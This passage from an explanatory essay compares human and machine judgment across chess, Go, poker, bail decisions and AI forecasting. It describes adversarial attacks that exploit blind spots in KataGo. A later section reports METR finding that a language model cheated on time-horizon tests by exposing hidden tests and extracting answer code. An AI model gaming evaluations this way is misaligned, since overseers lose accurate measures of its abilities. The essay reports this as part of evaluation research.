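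Research on human mistakes also suggests that state of mind is a minor cause of them. In 2016 Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan compared people's chess moves with perfect play in endings with few pieces left, where computers have worked out the result of every position. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. The study did not measure emotion, but if panic caused most mistakes, the time left should have been a better predictor.

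A bias toward familiar ideas can make chess players miss better moves. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave players a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Many who found the familiar sequence missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first idea. The strongest players were the least prone to this bias, so it probably explains little of the gap between champions and chess programs.

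### Learning without human examples

Human habits can also hold back a machine that learns from people. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first trained on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games alone. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of starting to train.

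This is some of the best evidence that machines gain from avoiding human bias, since the human examples contained mistakes that a learner copied. But AlphaGo Zero could learn without them only because the rules of Go let a computer generate and score as many games as it needs. AlphaZero, which learned chess in the same way, played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of processors, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Bail judges and investors have no simulator that can generate and score decisions in this way.

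People also played better Go once they could study the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved after AlphaGo appeared, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Professionals presumably felt as much pressure as ever, so part of their earlier disadvantage was a lack of knowledge.

### Poker and the cost of anger

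Poker should give an unemotional player a larger advantage, because a player can make good decisions and still lose for hours through bad luck. Players call the reckless play that follows a painful loss "tilt". Yet the first strong programs lost at poker too. In 2015 Claudico, from Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University, lost about 730,000 chips to four professionals over 80,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. Its successor Libratus, which was equally incapable of tilt, won about 1.77 million chips over 120,000 hands in 2017.

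In 2019 Noam Brown and Sandholm reported that a third program, Pluribus, had beaten professionals at six-player poker. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself and adjusting its choices according to *regret*, which here is only a number, equal to what another action would have earned minus what the chosen action earned. Suppose the program calls a bet and loses $100, when folding would have lost $40 and raising would have won $20. Its regret is 60 for not folding and 120 for not raising, so next time it folds with probability 60/180 and raises with probability 120/180. The program adds up its regrets over many simulated hands, and its strategy settles. Training took about eight days on a single server. In a real game Pluribus also searched a few actions ahead, allowing for opponents who might start to fold, call or raise more often.

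In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million playing poker. After a correction that removed some of the luck, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, or $4.80 when the big blind (a compulsory bet that sets the stakes) is $100. The standard error was 0.025 big blinds, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the researchers put the chance of such a result from luck alone at about 3%.

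Calm matters in poker because a player has to bluff at the right rate. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. An opponent who calls wins $200 if the bet is a bluff and loses $100 if it isn't. If the player bluffs with probability p, calling earns on average

p × 200 − (1 − p) × 100

which is zero when p is one-third. A player who bluffs at that rate gives the opponent nothing to exploit. If anger leads her to bluff half the time, calling earns $50 on average, so she has made the opponent a gift of $50. But a program whose strategy made it bluff half the time would lose the same amount without any anger, and only better calculation would correct it.

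Gary Smith, Michael Levere and Robert Kurtzman found in 2009 that experienced online poker players typically changed their style after a big win or loss, and especially that they played less cautiously after a big loss. The data covered the players' choices but not their feelings, so the cause may have been the preference for risk that people show when facing a loss, rather than emotion.

An experiment that manipulated anger found a more limited effect. In 2015 Michael Laakasuo, Jussi Palomäki and Mikko Salmela had 459 people read either a story meant to make them angry or a neutral one, then solve five poker problems. Anger made their decisions less accurate, but only when a picture of a pair of eyes followed the cursor. Real players are usually watched too, but reading a story is a much milder provocation than losing a month's income.

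These studies cannot show how much of Pluribus's profit came from tilt. If its opponents played angrily in one hand out of 50 and lost an extra big blind each time, that would cost them 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand, less than half of what they lost. Pluribus did not adapt to individual opponents, so it did not change its play to exploit anyone who was upset. It also made a type of bet that professionals traditionally avoid, which suggests that some of its profit came from strategy.

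### Judges and bail

When someone is arrested in the United States, a judge may have to decide within minutes whether to release the person before trial. Judges make many of these decisions, and each rests on a prediction, so they are a good place to compare people with software. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used about 550,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The algorithm estimated that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

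Judges released about three-quarters of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those missed court. In a simulation, the algorithm reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

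A serious weakness of these figures is that nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court. The simulation assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But a judge may have jailed a man for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat to run away.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by using differences between judges, who receive cases almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 out of 100 similar defendants, and 14 miss court. The algorithm then jails the 10 defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If 7 of those 10 had missed court, 11 failures remain among 80 released defendants, compared with the strict judge's 14. Every outcome is known because the lenient judge released all 90. The algorithm also beat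 the stricter judges in the real data. However, the test covers only defendants whom a lenient judge would release, so it cannot confirm the full 24.7%.

The judges' errors seem to have come from both noise and bias. The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, and following its predictions gave better results than the decisions themselves, as Goldberg had found with clinicians. The model applied the judges' usual pattern consistently. Whatever led the judges away from that pattern, whether mood or a defendant's manner, did more harm than good overall. In a later paper, Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the study, describes the same judge treating similar cases differently from day to day.

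Some of the errors were systematic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, drawing on the same research, describes a "current offense bias": judges give too much weight to the present charge, so they are too lenient with high-risk people accused of something minor and too harsh with low-risk people accused of something serious. Ludwig and Mullainathan later found that a defendant's face in the police photograph helped predict whether a judge would jail him, even after accounting for the charge and record.

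Emotion also has some effect on judges' decisions. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan studied juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the state's best-known college football team lost a game it had been expected to win. Unexpected defeats are rare, though, so even a large effect in those weeks could explain little of the total error over 17 years.

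The algorithm also had the advantage of learning from the outcomes of hundreds of thousands of cases, whereas a judge sees far fewer and may never hear what happened to a defendant she released. An algorithm trained on 50 cases would be just as unaffected by football losses but would probably do much worse than the judges. The result also comes from a simulation. Megan Stevenson found that when Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score, releases rose only a little, and the judges gradually went back to their old habits.

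### AI against expert forecasters

Language models now compete with the best human forecasters on questions about politics, business and science. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which the ten best AI systems, or bots, face ten professional forecasters on the same questions. If the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(probability from the bots / probability from the professionals)

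so zero means that the teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.0. That is what they would score on an event that happened if the professionals had given it a 60% chance and the bots only 49%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25 on 99 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the following season, when the professionals' lead was far too small to rule out luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

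Results from two other forecasting contests look better for AI. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, the test gave a p-value of 0.41, so it found no significant difference, though this does not prove that there is none.

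The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares machines that keep improving with people as they performed in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

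Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market price, which reflects what other people think. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, calculates that 442 entrants had done worse than the price by 11 August 2026 and that none had reliably beaten it. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored nearly all entrants.

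These contests don't show how much of the bots' improvement came from less bias, less noise or more information, a breakdown that Satopää and colleagues made for people. Metaculus has the closest thing to an experiment. It ran 65 of its own bots with the same instructions, including eight pairs in which both bots used the same model but different amounts of reasoning. The bot that reasoned longer won in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. With GPT-5.1, longer reasoning raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3. It could have made the bots less biased, less noisy or better at using the news, and this test doesn't separate these explanations. In another test, eleven bots used an older model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching the web, and their scores were close enough for chance to explain the differences.

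The instructions contain a useful bias. They tell the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in that tournament resolved to "no", so the advice probably helped.

People who build or work with AI forecasting systems mostly credit their performance to speed and information. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. He thinks AI judgment is generally worse than human judgment, but that judgment matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when they don't have time for analysis. He also says the bots sometimes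 misapply probability and are too sure of their reasoning, so they are hardly free of bias. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also credits large amounts of public and private data.

The bots can practise repeatedly on the same past event, an advantage people can't copy because they can't forget the outcome. According to the Hindustan Times, companies can give a bot only the information that existed on a past date, have it forecast an event that has since happened, and repeat this with different instructions.

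Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. A conditional question asks, for instance, how likely a market crash is if a certain party wins the election. Many real decisions depend on such questions, and experts who spoke to the blog still expected the best superforecasters to be better than AI at them.

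### Blind spots in the strongest systems

KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any professional, loses to a trick that a person can learn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games, though amateurs can beat it. The program gets KataGo to form a ring around a group of the program's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a leading program without help from a computer.

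The same attack worked without adjustment on other superhuman Go programs, so different systems had learned similar errors. People do not share this bias. The programs' practice against human opponents or copies of themselves did not reveal it, because neither normally builds the positions the attack uses.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes what happened next.

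| Opponent | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the defence | superhuman settings | over 97% |
| December 2023 version, trained against the attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 version, trained against further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) suggests that the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work, since the attackers' win rates fell. But even with sixteen times as much search, the last version still lost to a new attack that used a larger, oblong ring. A different kind of neural network also lost to newly trained attackers. A person who had fallen for the trick once would probably watch for rings of any shape.

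Language models can also cheat on tests, which makes even their strengths hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to find its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

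| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The result can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model tries ten very long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those three tasks are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Since the cut-off is 50%, tasks of this length are beyond the model's reach under the first count but within it under the other two. METR does not consider any of its three figures for the real model a robust measurement, and other evidence leads it to think that the model is not far ahead of its rivals.

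The model's persistence and skill at finding ways to raise its score are advantages when the score measures the right thing. Guilt kept the shop manager honest and gave him a reason to avoid such shortcuts even when nobody was checking. Developers have to give a system without guilt some other restraint.

### The sources compared

Sotala's list of the advantages of digital minds includes many of those in the table below, but only some relate to emotion or bias.

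| Advantage | Evidence | Does it depend on lacking emotion or bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A bot does a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour. | No |
| Search | Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, and Pluribus searched ahead during each hand. | No. Bernstein's calm program searched only a little and lost. |
| Memory | Deep Blue could draw on records of 700,000 grandmaster games, and computers now store perfect play for chess endings with few pieces. | No |
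| Data | AlphaZero learned from 44 million games, and the bail algorithm from hundreds of thousands of cases with known outcomes. | No. Data from people can pass on their biases. |
| Copying | AlphaZero practised on thousands of processors at once, and Pluribus trained against copies of itself. | No. Copies also share their blind spots. |
| Persistence | Libratus repaired weaknesses in its strategy overnight during a 20-day match. | Partly. Machines don't tire, but Gemma's frustration and Gemini's panic show that a model's work can still deteriorate. |
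| Low noise | A consistent model of the judges made better bail decisions than the judges did. | Partly. Changing moods cause some human noise, but language models have random errors too. |
| Less bias | AlphaGo Zero beat a network trained on human games, and judges gave the current charge too much weight. | Yes for bias, though KataGo's blind spot shows that a machine can have biases that people lack. Calm adds something in poker, but its share of the winnings is unknown. |
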